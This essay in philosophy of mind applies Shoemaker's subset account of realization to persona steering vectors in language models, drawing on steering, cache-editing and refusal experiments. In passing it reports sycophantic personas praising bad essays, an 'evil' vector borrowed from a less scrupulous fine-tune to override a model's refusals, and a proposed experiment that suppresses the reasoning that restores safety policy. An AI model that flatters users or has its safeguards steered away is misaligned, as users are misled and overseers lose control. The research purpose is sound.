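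*How Counterpart Theory Saves Nonreductive Physicalism* defends a rival to the subset account, on which mental tokens have *more* causal powers than their physical realizers. To decide between the two views, one would have to look for powers that the character has and the feature lacks, and a list of the feature's extra effects doesn't show whether there are any.

A feature would probably have extra effects even if it realized nothing. Every later layer computes from the whole activation, so it would be surprising if an internal state had exactly one kind of effect. Steering toward quite different behaviours also tends to change how terse or elaborate replies are, so many side effects are poor evidence about any particular feature.

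### Is the condition too easy to meet?

Extra powers create a different problem for the subset account from the one in the argument for violation. If a realizer may have any number of them, it seems that one can always satisfy the condition by choosing a big enough state.

Towl describes the extreme case, an "uber-property" that combines all the causal powers an object has at a given time. For a language model, this would include the weights and every activation. If the model is currently being flattering, pedantic and gloomy, its uber-property seems to include the powers of the flatterer, the pedant and the pessimist, and so to meet the condition trivially for all three. Towl introduces the uber-property for another purpose, to defend higher-level properties against the charge that they add nothing to their realizers. An object's mass also adds nothing to its uber-property, but we don't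 reject mass for that reason. The example also shows that the subset condition does little to identify which state realizes a character.

The problem is less severe than it first appears, because the weights alone do not meet the subset condition for every character that some prompt could bring out. A model that would flatter if told to has the power to praise a bad essay *if instructed to flatter*, whereas the flatterer has the power to praise it without that instruction. By Shoemaker's test, conditional powers are the same only if their conditions are the same, so these are different powers.

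Larger states also do not always have more powers. In Gibb's knife example, adding *made of butter* to *knife-shaped* takes a power away, and the same could happen in a model. A flattery feature might have the power to produce praise for a poem if the rest of the activation represents a poem. A complete activation that includes the feature but represents an essay lacks that power, because the rest of its content is already fixed.

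This helps with the largest states, but not with those that are only slightly too large. Suppose we combine the flattery feature with one irrelevant component, such as a preference for British spelling. The combination probably keeps all of the flatterer's powers, so it meets the condition as well as the feature does. The same would probably be true if we added a second or third irrelevant component.

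The subset condition has a similar problem with characters, because it doesn't determine which ones are real. A feature with n powers has 2ⁿ − 2 non-empty proper subsets. The feature with the powers to praise, agree and lengthen has six, and a feature with twenty powers has more than a million. One of the six, {agree, lengthen}, would belong to a character that accepts false claims at length but never gives compliments. By the subset condition alone, this character is as good a candidate for being real as the flatterer. In *Not So Weak Emergence*, Paolini Paoletti (2024) objects to Wilson that even if we grant that only some subsets correspond to higher-level features, we still need to know why one subset does and another doesn't.

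Towl answers that genuine properties correspond to powers that tend to occur together, so that finding one is evidence of the others. A coffee cup can leave a round mark in clay and can look ivory, but knowing that something does the first gives us no reason to expect the second. Salt and sugar both dissolve in water, but by different mechanisms, and no science treats "salt-sugar" as a kind. Towl also thinks that physically different things can share a genuine property if something explains why they have the same powers, and gives the example of neural networks that have learned the same task. Chatbots might be another example. If several developers reward replies that users like, it would be no coincidence that their differently built models all praise bad essays and accept false claims. This is a good answer, but it relies on facts about which powers occur together, and the subset condition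 doesn't contain those facts.

### Does the clause about conjunctions help?

Shoemaker already saw that the condition was too easy to meet, so he excluded any realizer that is a conjunction of the realized property with something else. Baysan explains in *Realization and causal powers* (2015) that without this exclusion every property would have a realizer, because any property can be conjoined with another that occurs with it. That would be a problem for physicalists, who need some fundamental properties that nothing realizes.

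The clause covers a property like *being a flatterer and writing in French*, which has the character itself as a conjunct. The flattery feature plus British spelling is also a conjunction, but the clause as worded doesn't cover it, because neither conjunct is the character. One is the character's *realizer*, and the clause doesn't mention realizers.

In other cases, the clause may exclude too much. Consider the feature with the powers to praise, agree and lengthen replies, and let L be the property of having just the power to lengthen replies. Being a flatterer and having L gives a model exactly the feature's powers. If properties with the same powers are the same property, the feature is this conjunction, and the clause disqualifies it as a realizer. Baysan shows that the same argument applies to any proposed realizer, because its surplus powers can be treated as a property and joined to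 the realized one. The clause would then rule out every case of realization.

Shoemaker replied that surplus powers don't always make up a property. A set of powers does so only if having some of them never guarantees having a power outside the set. Scarlet's surplus over red fails this test. It includes the power to make Alice peck, but anything with that power is scarlet, so it can also make Sophie peck, which is one of red's powers. Scarlet is therefore not a conjunction of red and something else. Shoemaker later allowed that scarlet might be such a conjunction, and required instead that the other conjunct narrow the ways in which the realized property's powers can operate. Whatever makes a red thing scarlet narrows how it looks red, but being square doesn't.

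Applied to steering, Shoemaker's distinction separates two kinds of side effect. Suppose the feature makes praise long and gushing but leaves other replies unchanged. The extra length is then a way of praising, much as scarlet is a way of being red, and the feature can count as a realizer. Now suppose the feature lengthens every reply, including answers to arithmetic problems, where there is nothing to praise. Lengthening can then occur without flattery, as squareness can occur without redness, and the feature looks like a mixture of the two. An experimenter could find out which it is by steering the model on questions that leave no room for flattery and measuring the length of the replies.

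Existing results suggest that many side effects are separable. Adarsh and colleagues could usually remove an unwanted change of manner with a second vector while keeping the steered preference. But the second vector may have masked a power that the feature still had, so this evidence is not conclusive.

Baysan objects that Shoemaker's revised clause is circular. The clause relies on one power narrowing another, as scarlet narrows red, and the subset account already counts that relation as realization. Baysan would instead require a realizer to be more fundamental than what it realizes. This rules out the property of being red and square as a realizer of being red, because it is presumably no more fundamental than being red. The requirement is less help with models, because an activation state is presumably more fundamental than a character even when it has many irrelevant components.

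Another of Baysan's suggestions, which would help more, is to require a realizer to be a *minimal base*, meaning that nothing less would be enough for the realized property. Baysan rejects this as part of the definition, partly because something "less than" C-fibre stimulation might be enough for pain in some other case, and partly because a theory of realization should explain why the realizer is enough instead of stipulating it. These objections apply only to the definition, so experimenters could still use minimality as a working rule, removing components from a state until the character begins to lose powers. The rule would eliminate British spelling at once, but not all extra effects, because the smallest state that produces flattery may still do other things.

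### Which causes a flattering reply, the character or the feature?

The objection that the feature contains too much is stronger as an objection about causes. According to Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning it should include enough to produce the effect and nothing the effect doesn't need. Suppose a bridge collapsed because a bolt snapped suddenly. If the bridge would have survived a gradual break, "the bolt snapped" leaves out something important. If it would have collapsed either way, "suddenly" is superfluous.

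Yablo makes this precise with the notion of screening off. One possible cause, x, screens off another, y, from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. A proportional cause then satisfies two conditions:

- No part of the cause screens it off from the effect.
- The cause screens off anything of which it is a part.

Socrates' drinking the hemlock is "part" of his guzzling it in the special sense that guzzling is drinking in a particular way. He would still have died if he had drunk it without guzzling, so the drinking screens off the guzzling and is the better candidate for the cause of his death.

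Suppose a model tells a user that a weak essay is brilliant. The model is a flatterer because it has the feature with the powers to praise, agree and lengthen. If it had been a flatterer without that feature, perhaps because another internal state realized the character, it would still have praised the essay. The character therefore screens off the feature and is the better candidate for the cause of the praise.

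However, the flatterer's readiness to agree with false claims wasn't needed either, since the model would still have praised the essay if it had been a mere admirer. So the admirer screens off the flatterer, and if we apply the principle strictly, neither the flatterer nor the feature is the cause of the praise. But if the reply also accepts the essay's claim that Napoleon won at Waterloo, both of the flatterer's powers are needed and the flatterer is proportional. If we want to explain why the reply ran to 900 words, and a flatterer without the feature would have stopped at 200, the feature is the better candidate. Neither is the better cause of everything the model writes, which is a reason to keep both in our account.

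All this assumes that the character is part of the feature in Yablo's sense. If Keeling and Street are right that a character exists in the exchange between user and model, the character may not be part of the feature, and then Yablo's conditions do not make the two compete. One could still require a real cause to screen off *every* other candidate, whether or not one is part of the other. Yablo calls this stronger requirement superproportionality and considers it absurdly strict. If any candidate has a 50% chance of screening off any other, the chance that none meets the requirement is about 56% with two candidates and 98% with five.

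Philosophers disagree about how much depends on the verdict. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* distinguishes three views of what is wrong with a disproportionate cause: the claim that it caused the effect may be false, true but less explanatory, or merely misleading. The paper reports that Yablo elsewhere treats proportionality as a preference rather than a necessary condition. Woodward (2021), in *Proportionality*, also thinks that it comes in degrees and that a causal claim can be true without it. This more modest view fits steering better. If adding a vector makes a model flatter users and write longer replies, it would be strange to deny that the resulting internal state caused the flattery just because it also lengthened the replies. It is more plausible that the character often gives the better explanation.

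Even if proportionality is only a preference, it needs some limit on how general a cause can be. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* discusses a pigeon that pecks at red targets but would also peck if someone offered it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum. A cause that lists all of these as alternatives is more general than the red target, but nobody would prefer it. "The model was a flatterer or was copying out a glowing review" is likewise more general than "the model was a flatterer" but a worse explanation. One common remedy is to prefer causes whose instances have something in common. On that view, being a flatterer needs the kind of unity that Towl requires of a genuine property.

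A harder problem is that something can pass the proportionality test without being a cause. *Part II* gives the example of a coin whose size and shape cause it to make a certain sound when it hits the floor. Coins of different values have different sizes, so if this coin had had a different value, it would probably have made a different sound. Its size and shape don't screen off its value in the way that would rule the value out, because the value isn't a more specific version of them. A character could be like the coin's value. "If the model had not been a flatterer, it would not have praised the essay" could be true only because flatterers generally have the feature, and the feature alone causes the praise. On the subset account, the cases would differ because the flatterer shares the feature's power to produce praise, whereas the coin's value does not share the power of its size and shape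 to produce the sound. But the claim that the flatterer shares this power is part of the hypothesis that the feature realizes the flatterer, so proportionality cannot establish that claim.

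## Can steering show that a persona feature lacks powers the character has?

The subset condition fails only if the persona feature lacks a power the character has. For example, it fails if a flattering character both praises bad essays and agrees with false claims, but the flattery feature makes the model praise bad essays and never makes it agree with false claims.

Evidence that a feature lacks a power is harder to interpret than evidence that it has an extra one. If steering makes replies longer, something about the intervention lengthens them. If steering does not make a model agree with false claims, the feature may lack that power, or the experimenters may have extracted a poor direction, added it at the wrong layer, or added too much or too little of it.

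### Characters who know things

The most natural candidates for missing powers involve characters with a biography. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours, which ranged from double spacing to portraying Marie Curie. They steered Llama-3.1-8B by adding a difference-of-means vector at layer 15. For the comparison, they simply told the same model who it was ("You are...") and then asked the question. A judge model scored from 0 to 100 how well each reply showed the target. These are the averages for four of the five groups of behaviour:

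| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Archetypes, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but cannot supply knowledge that is not already active. The Curie character can tell a user how she discovered radium. Adding a "Curie vector" may make the model sound like a scientist of her time, but it does not seem to bring out the facts of her life. If so, the feature lacks the character's power to recount them.

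The ranking of the groups is less certain than the table makes it look. In Bas and Novak's description of how scores change with steering strength, archetypes reach some of the highest peaks and personality traits peak lower. Only the poor result for public figures appears in both the table and that description. Bas and Novak also tested only one model at one layer, and steering toward public figures might work better at a different layer.

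Another difficulty is that the steered replies were poor in general. They averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, against about 80 and 88 for prompted replies. Replies this incoherent are unlikely to show whether the model can produce facts about radium.

The way the vector is made may also explain the result. A difference of means keeps whatever the replies in character have in common. If one reply in a hundred mentions radium and another mentions Warsaw, each fact contributes only about a hundredth of the average, while a manner shared by all the replies is kept in full. The model has the facts, since it scored 89.1 for public figures when prompted. So the vector may lack a power that the model's internal state has when it is prompted to play Curie.

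There may also be no single Curie feature. *Where is the Mind?* distinguishes personas, stable profiles that a model tends to settle into, from shallower roles that it can play on request. On this view, models can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona, and the same is presumably true of Curie. The failure would then be expected, but single directions would be plausible realizers for only a few characters.

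### Traits that do not respond to steering

A larger survey shows how many kinds of failure there are. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They steered at several layers with strengths from 0 to 2.5, and a judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100. They then sorted the traits using two numbers: B, the average score without steering, and Δ, the average gain at full strength:

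Δ = mean over layers of (score at α = 2.5 − score at α = 0)

A trait is *natural* if B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10, which means the model already shows the trait and steering adds little. It is *steerable* if B is below 70 and Δ is at least 10. It is *intractable* if B is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or if the usual procedure produces no usable direction.

| Area | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
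|---|---|---|
| Conduct of a therapist (17 traits) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General personality and style (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, leaving out "evil" |
| Primary-school teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Work as an AI agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

All nine agentic traits, such as resourcefulness and curiosity, are natural in both models. Steering toward resourcefulness barely makes the model more resourceful, but this is not evidence of a missing power, because a trait that already scores 95 can gain at most 5 points. Subtracting the direction to see whether the trait disappears would be more informative, but Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically.

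The intractable traits look like better candidates, but a trait can get that label even if steering raises it at some layer or strength. Because Δ is an average over layers, a direction that raised a trait by 40 points at one of five layers and had no effect at the other four would have a Δ of 8, and the trait would count as intractable. Δ also compares only the two ends of the range of steering strengths. Bas and Novak found that trait scores typically rise with steering strength and then fall, so a trait could respond well at a strength of 1 and show no gain at 2.5.

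Zeng and colleagues could not extract a direction for "evil" from gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write the necessary examples when the system prompt mentioned evil. They instead extracted the direction from a public variant of the model, fine-tuned to be less scrupulous, and added it to the original. At the best setting, the steered model's replies averaged 61.6 for evil. The standard deviation was about 44 points, close to the largest possible for that average, so many replies were probably thoroughly evil and many others not evil at all.

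The original model can therefore produce evil replies when it is in a suitable internal state, even though the usual procedure could not find such a state. Without random vectors for comparison, it is unclear how much of the effect depends on that exact direction. It is also unknown whether the original model ever enters a similar state on its own.

### The same direction in different characters

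Most steering experiments begin with the default Assistant, and a feature that fails to do something there may do it in another character. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a striking case. They gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, recorded which one it chose to do, and used the choices to give each task a utility, a number for how much the model favours it. They then looked for a direction w that predicts a task's utility from the activation h at the end of the request:

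predicted utility = w · h + b

where b is a constant. They fitted w to the default Assistant's choices alone.

Steering with w meant adding it to the activations for the text of one task and subtracting it for the other. Under six prompted characters (a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, a sadist called Damien Kross, and Aura, an AI that believes it is conscious), reversing the steering moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95% on average. Kross's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's, but steering could make even Kross choose a harmless task over a harmful one, so w probably doesn't just strengthen obedience to the character prompt.

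When the model wrote freely, w's effects depended on the character. It seemed to make Kross more evil and the contrarian more contrarian. In the Assistant, it changed the model's stance and its willingness to do things, but ratings of evil stayed at the bottom of the scale. Someone who tested w only on the Assistant would conclude that it has no power to increase cruelty, but might mistake it for a cruelty direction if they had tested it only on Kross.

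These results may not hold for other models. In Qwen-3.5-122B, Gilg and colleagues could predict preferences in the same way, but steering had no comparable effect. When they trained a sadistic character into that model's weights, a direction fitted to the Assistant barely predicted the sadist's preferences. They also found several quite different directions that predict preferences, so w is not *the* preference feature even in Gemma.

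A trait's direction can also change with the character a model plays. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that traits such as assertiveness had different directions when extracted while models played different characters. These differences matched differences in how the models behaved under steering.

A power could seem to be missing because assertiveness has different directions in different personas. Suppose its direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8) in the Assistant and (0.8, 0.6, 0) in a pirate. The dot product of these vectors is 0.36, so adding five times the Assistant's direction to the pirate's activations moves them only 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 units along the pirate's direction. If the pirate hardly becomes more assertive, the experimenter has learned little about the pirate's own assertiveness feature. But the Assistant's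 direction would then be a poor candidate for realizing assertiveness in the model as a whole, and would at most realize it in the Assistant.

### What a model stores from earlier replies

Characters also have powers that extend over a conversation. If a model has claimed to be conscious in its last five replies, the character behind those claims will probably appear in the next one. It is not obvious how a feature in the model's current activations could account for this.

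*Where is the Mind?* describes two small experiments on this question, both using Qwen3 32B and the long conversation from *The Assistant Axis* in which a simulated user draws the model into talking about its own consciousness. In the first, the experimenters capped the model's activations near the Assistant's usual position only while it was writing. This kept its replies near the Assistant end of the axis but barely changed its activations while it read the user's messages. The state that marks the character therefore seems to lapse during each user message, and something must bring it back.

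The second experiment tested whether that something was in the model's cache. As a model processes each token, every attention head stores two vectors: a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the information. When the model writes a new token, its attention heads look up relevant keys and bring in the matching values. The experimenters let the model process the whole conversation, then shifted the stored vectors toward the Assistant in layers 32 to 47. They shifted only the vectors for tokens in the model's own past replies and left the text of the conversation unchanged.

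They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original cache and a "language model" with the edited one. They also asked twelve questions about experience, morality and safety, and a judge rated ten answers to each from 0 (fully the Assistant) to 9 (fully the conscious character). The average fell from 5.5 to 2.1 with the edited cache.

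This is preliminary evidence from one model and one conversation, but it answers the worry about persistence. The model computes its keys and values from activations that contain the persona feature, so a feature that is active during one reply can help bring the character back in the next. However, editing only the keys and values stored from earlier in the conversation was enough to change the character in the current reply. These stored keys and values therefore seem to be part of what realizes the character, along with the model's current activations.

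### Does the feature have the power conditionally?

If a persona feature seems to lack a power, one can reply that it has the power provided the rest of the network responds in the right way. This reply fits the account in *Where is the Mind?*, which describes persona directions as "gateway features" that open up ways of processing already contained in the weights. Models trained on insecure code have named Hitler as a dinner guest, though that training can hardly have taught them whom to invite. More plausibly, the training shifts a persona feature, which makes existing pathways available. Steering also tends to work in the middle layers and to do almost nothing in the last ones, as one would expect if a persona feature must be in place before the model selects a pathway.

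On this view, the Curie feature could have the power to produce her recollections *if her biography is active*. But Curie, as a character, has the power to recount her discovery if someone asks about it. By Shoemaker's test, powers with different conditions are different powers, so the feature's conditional power is not the power Curie has. The same applies to Gemma's preference direction, which can make replies crueller if a cruel character is already active, because a cruel character does not need another one to be active first.

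Some extra conditions seem harmless, though. Every persona direction needs suitable later layers to have its effects, much as a key needs a suitable lock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) discusses Shoemaker's example of a key that opens his front door. If he replaces the lock, the key can no longer open the door, though the key hasn't changed. Shoemaker concludes that being able to open his front door is not a genuine property of the key, which has only the power to open locks of a certain type. Jennifer McKitrick replies that many dispositions, such as weight and visibility, do depend on surroundings.

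If Shoemaker is right, a flattery direction's genuine power is to affect later layers of a certain type, which seems different from a power to flatter. The simplest solution is to compare the feature and the character within one model with fixed weights. Both then depend on the same later layers, so the extra condition does not affect the comparison. However, this means the direction realizes the character only in that model, and perhaps only until the developers retrain it.

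Conditions that change from prompt to prompt raise a bigger problem. A Curie direction that produces her recollections only if the prompt supplies her biography realizes at most her manner. Such conditional powers are also too easy to have, because even a direction for British spelling could "produce" Curie's recollections if the prompt named her and described her life. To test whether the Curie direction contributes anything, an experimenter could give a model the biography and compare its replies under no steering, under the Curie direction and under a random vector of the same length. If the three sets of replies recounted her life equally well, the prompt alone would explain the recollections.

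### Is the feature only part of the realizer?

One can also accept that the feature lacks the power and look for a larger state that has it. For Curie, the larger state might combine the state behind her manner with those that represent her discoveries, colleagues and century. For the character that claimed to be conscious, it would include stored keys and values from earlier replies.

*Where is the Mind?* makes a similar proposal, although it is about which things associated with a language model might count as minds. On its model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that contribute to its behaviour when a given persona is active. These mechanisms include much more than a direction. If one of them supplies the facts and another the tone, it doesn't matter that neither could portray the character alone.

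This reply fits the evidence best, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the direction realizes the character. The direction becomes at most a core realizer, as C-fibre firing is for pain. We then learn less about the subset condition from experiments on the direction, because a power the direction lacks may belong to another part of the realizer. For example, a finding that the Curie direction lacks the power to recount her discoveries would no longer be evidence that the condition fails.

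The reply also needs limits, since a large enough state can include almost any power the feature lacks. Adding a second state to the flattery feature to supply the missing agreement would be reasonable if the two regularly occurred together in flattering replies and affected each other, but arbitrary if they were unrelated. The cache experiment is useful here because the experimenters changed a specific part of the proposed realizer, left the text alone and found that the character largely disappeared. A similar experiment could prompt a model to be Curie and remove the supposed Curie direction. If the model still recounted her life but no longer sounded like her, those two abilities would have different realizers.

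One could instead propose that the Curie direction realizes a smaller character, such as a sober, old-fashioned scientist with no particular biography. Bas and Novak come close to this when they suggest that steering can shift the style of a reply but not the substance of an identity. But anyone who proposes a smaller character should describe it before looking at the results. Otherwise, they could always shrink the character to fit whatever the direction does.

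### Is the power masked?

A feature can also have a power that something else prevents from showing. Philosophers' usual example is a fragile glass in protective packing. The glass will not break if struck, but most philosophers would still call it fragile, because the packing prevents the breaking without changing the glass. The packing *masks* the glass's disposition to break. A glass heated until it is soft, by contrast, has lost that disposition and will not shatter even without the packing.

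Steering provides a simple case of masking. Zeng and colleagues added two persona vectors to Qwen3-8B at once, for all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. In 40 pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when each vector acted alone. All 40 were pairs of steerable traits, and none included a natural trait. It would be strange to say that a vector in one of these pairs had lost its power, since it is the same list of numbers in both runs and works again without the other vector.

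Zeng and colleagues used the borrowed evil vector to steer gpt-oss-20b, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Some replies were still refusals. In the reasoning for these, the model began to move toward harmful content, then wrote that this was a problem and returned to the safety policy. This reasoning seems to block the evil feature's effect, but the feature may instead be too weak to produce evil replies on those prompts. We can't tell which explanation is right just by observing the refusals.

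An experiment to separate a masked power from a lost one has to remove the suspected mask and leave the feature alone. For gpt-oss-20b, that could mean suppressing the internal state that turns the reasoning back toward the policy. One would do this both with and without the evil vector, because removing the mask might make replies more evil by itself. Suppose, with made-up scores for evil, that the results came out in one of these two ways:

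| | Mask in place | Mask removed |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2 | 5 |
| Steering, if the power is masked | 4 | 60 |
| Steering, if the power is absent | 4 | 7 |

In the masked case, steering adds 2 points with the mask in place and 55 without it. In the other case, it adds 2 points either way. A random vector of the same length should add little once the mask is gone, or the effect would not be specific to the feature. Removing the mask by training the model to refuse less might give the feature a power it did not have before, so an intervention that the experimenters can switch off again is safer.

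The incoherence that steering causes might also mask the direction's power to bring out facts about Curie. Izawa and colleagues found that steered models could still answer multiple-choice questions about general knowledge when their longer replies made no sense. One could therefore steer a model toward Curie and ask it to choose its own place of birth from four cities. If it picked Warsaw much more often than an unsteered model did, the direction would have some power to bring out her biography, which incoherence had masked in longer replies. If it picked Warsaw no more often, incoherence would be a poor explanation for the missing facts.

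According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reject the usual description of the packed glass. They hold that it is disposed to break *when struck without its packing*, but not disposed to break when struck. If they are right, a masked power is a conditional power, and the evil feature has only the power to produce evil replies if nothing in the reasoning prevents them. We would then have to ask whether the evil character's own powers carry the same condition. Perhaps some do, since a cruel person who can be talked out of cruelty is still cruel.

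Masking raises a problem even on the usual view. If the mask is complete, the replies are those of the ordinary Assistant, and no evil character appears in them. The feature might still have all of the evil character's powers and so meet the subset condition. But a realizer is supposed to make the realized property present, and here the feature would be present without the character. One could say instead that the evil character is present but hidden, as a malicious person might hide their malice at a job interview. That position is coherent, but it implies that a character can exist without any reply expressing it, so we could no longer tell from a model's replies alone which characters it has.

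## How could a character's causal powers be specified?

To test the subset condition, we need a list of the feature's powers and a list of the character's. Steering experiments help with the first list, but the test is worthless if they also supply the second. Suppose an experimenter steers a model toward flattery, finds that it praises bad essays, agrees with false claims and writes longer replies, and lists all three as powers of the flatterer. The two lists are then identical by construction, so no result could have violated the condition.

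The same circularity can arise in less obvious ways. Researchers may start with an independent list but remove whatever steering fails to produce, reasoning that it can't have been essential to the character. Or they may use the same prompts to define the character and to extract the direction, which almost guarantees some agreement between the lists. The character's list can still come from behaviour, as long as researchers observe unsteered models and settle the list before steering begins.

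*As X, Do Y* (2026) shows that specifying a character's causal powers needn't be hard. The study tests whether subtracting a persona's contribution from a model's activations also removes the persona from its replies. The researchers chose telltale words for each persona from its written description, such as "scalability" and "redundancy" for an engineer and "feel heard" for a counsellor. They then searched for these words in replies written with and without the subtraction. They had chosen the words without using the model's replies, so the subtraction had a real chance of failing.

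### Powers in the story and powers in the conversation

A character has some causal powers only within the story and others outside it. Claims about characters divide in the same way. *What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026) mentions the claims that Frodo Baggins lived at Bag End, which holds within the story, and that Tolkien created him, which holds outside it. When a chatbot plays a wizard, the wizard can turn a prince into a frog only within the story. Including that spell among the powers that the subset condition covers would refute the condition too easily, because no activation can turn a prince into a frog and the condition would fail for every such wizard a model has played.

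A character's actual powers are its powers to affect things outside the story. The wizard can make a child laugh, keep a user typing until midnight or draw the user into playing the apprentice. Mallory (2023) begins *Fictionalism about Chatbots* with more serious examples, such as spreading propaganda and giving people health information. One can regard a chatbot's character as a fiction and still accept that all these effects are real.

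Most fictional powers have an actual counterpart, which belongs on the list of a character's causal powers. For example, the counterpart of turning princes into frogs is producing a text in which a prince becomes a frog. Some fictional powers also become actual when a model has tools. A villain in a chat window who boasts of wiping a hospital's records is only telling a story, but the same villain might delete them if the model has access to the hospital's computers. We can list this as a conditional power to delete the records *if connected to the computers*, which the villain has in both settings.

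One might object that a character's actual powers belong to someone else, since it is Tolkien who makes readers cry over Frodo. Keeling and Street treat the characters in chatbot conversations as different in kind from Frodo, because the user and model produce them together during the conversation. Anyone who doubts this can still read the list as the effects of a stable pattern of replies, which is all the subset account needs.

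### Written descriptions

The simplest method is to describe the character in writing. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) do this for four traits in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They admit that "persona" has no precise definition yet, and for practical purposes they define each persona by a plain-language description and a rubric for scoring replies. Their evil persona, for instance, actively seeks to harm or manipulate people.

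A description like that leaves open why the character does harm. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil replies by the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, in response to a challenge to one's pride, for the sake of an ideal, and for pleasure. Wounded pride and idealism were rare, perhaps partly because of the prompts. The description fits an inquisitor and a sadist equally well, so two experimenters who start from it could write quite different lists. They could add detail until the lists agreed, but each detail would also narrow the character.

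Descriptions also tend to name traits, while the condition compares powers, so "warm" has to become something like "makes an anxious user more willing to go on" before anyone can test it. The telltale words in *As X, Do Y* are easy to check but shallow. A doctor's reply counts as in character if it contains the word "symptoms", however it uses the word, while an engineer's reply that explains redundancy in other terms may not count.

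A model may also behave in line with a persona without speaking as that persona. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studies long-running AI agents and distinguishes enacting a persona from merely representing it. In one experiment, after the agents' behaviour had recovered, the persona was the "I" of the replies in only 1 of 18 sessions without the persona in the system prompt, compared with all 17 control sessions that kept it there. A written description should therefore specify whether speaking as the character is one of the listed powers.

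### Scores on a fixed list of behaviours

Scoring every character on the same list of behaviours can reduce the vagueness. Ong and colleagues fixed their 67 behaviours in advance and did not drop any to fit the results. For 64 of them, the judge model's instructions include an example of each score. For a flatterer, one could prompt an unsteered model to flatter, then score it and the default Assistant on all 67 behaviours. The flatterer's powers would be the behaviours on which it scores at least half a point higher. This might reveal powers that nobody would have thought to include in a description.

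The choice of list matters, though. Ong and colleagues' list covers seven groups of behaviours: core assistant work, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. It suits a helpdesk assistant better than a character like Iago. The 67 scores also don't amount to 67 powers. The side effects in their matrices had only about five effective dimensions, against 23 to 26 when they shuffled the entries. If ten scores rise together because replies have become more elaborate, counting them as ten powers would be a mistake.

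Averages also hide the conditions under which a character behaves a certain way. Yuan (2026), in *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, points out that evaluations based on personality questionnaires usually rely on aggregate scores and discard the correlations within each instance. Suppose one character is mildly agreeable to everybody, while another grovels to professors and sneers at students. Both could have the same average agreeableness score, but their conditional powers are very different. A useful list would need separate scores for different kinds of user and request.

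### The beliefs and desires that best predict its conduct

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist approach to language models. *Where is the Mind?* explains that, for interpretationists, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. The attributions should also be coherent and fairly simple. Goldstein and Lederman's proposal for chatbots, "HHH+0", is that a chatbot tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also pursues goals that the prompt specifies.

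We can derive a list of powers from this by working out what an agent with the given beliefs and desires would do in various circumstances. Suppose a flatterer wants the user's approval and believes that praise wins it. It should then praise weak essays, accept false claims, and keep its replies short for a user who has asked for brevity. The last prediction is especially useful because we can infer from it, before any steering, that writing at length is not in general one of the flatterer's powers. If steering lengthens every reply, even for users who hate long ones, the extra length is surplus.

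A character's causal powers are hard to specify because different sets of desires can fit the same conduct. A model that praises everything might want approval, might want to avoid arguments, or might just have a habit of praising. These hypotheses predict the same response to most essays, but they differ when a user writes, "I can't stand flattery, so tear this to pieces." A model that wants approval should then criticize the essay, while one that praises out of habit should keep praising it. An experimenter can try this on an unsteered model with a flattering character, and choose between the hypotheses before listing the character's causal powers.

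It is less clear that models behave consistently enough for the method to work. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world. But they consider it an open question whether models have robust dispositions to act, though behaviour in games suggests they might. In *Where is the Mind?*, Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin add that HHH+0 predicts badly when a conversation draws out a character that claims to be conscious. They call this character Aura, a name they take from Chalmers, and it can appear without any instruction to play one. They think attributing different beliefs and desires to different personas would predict behaviour better.

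One could also look for the beliefs inside the model. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* gives four criteria for counting a representation as a belief: it should generally be true, fit with the system's other representations, occur across domains and help to produce output. As the paper's title suggests, tools for looking inside a model can't identify beliefs without evidence from behaviour. If that evidence came from steering with the feature being tested, the reasoning would again be circular.

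Even a perfect set of beliefs and desires would leave some things out. A pirate doesn't say "yer" in order to get anything.

### The repertoire of a region in persona space

Beckmann and Butlin suggest another way to find out what a character can do. They defend three hypotheses about persona space, the space that persona directions form.

The first hypothesis is that persona directions are gateway features, as described earlier, and shape behaviour in most contexts. Besides the odd generalization from insecure code, they cite evidence that training on narrow harmful tasks can reduce a model's error faster by shifting it along a persona direction than by teaching it the narrow habit alone. They also cite the preference direction found by Gilg and colleagues, which in the Assistant is strongly active for creative writing and only weakly active for writing a phishing email, but in an evil persona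 becomes strongly active for phishing. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) adds an example from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, where a compliant persona gates refusal. This hypothesis has the best support of the three, although much of the evidence comes from one trait, evil.

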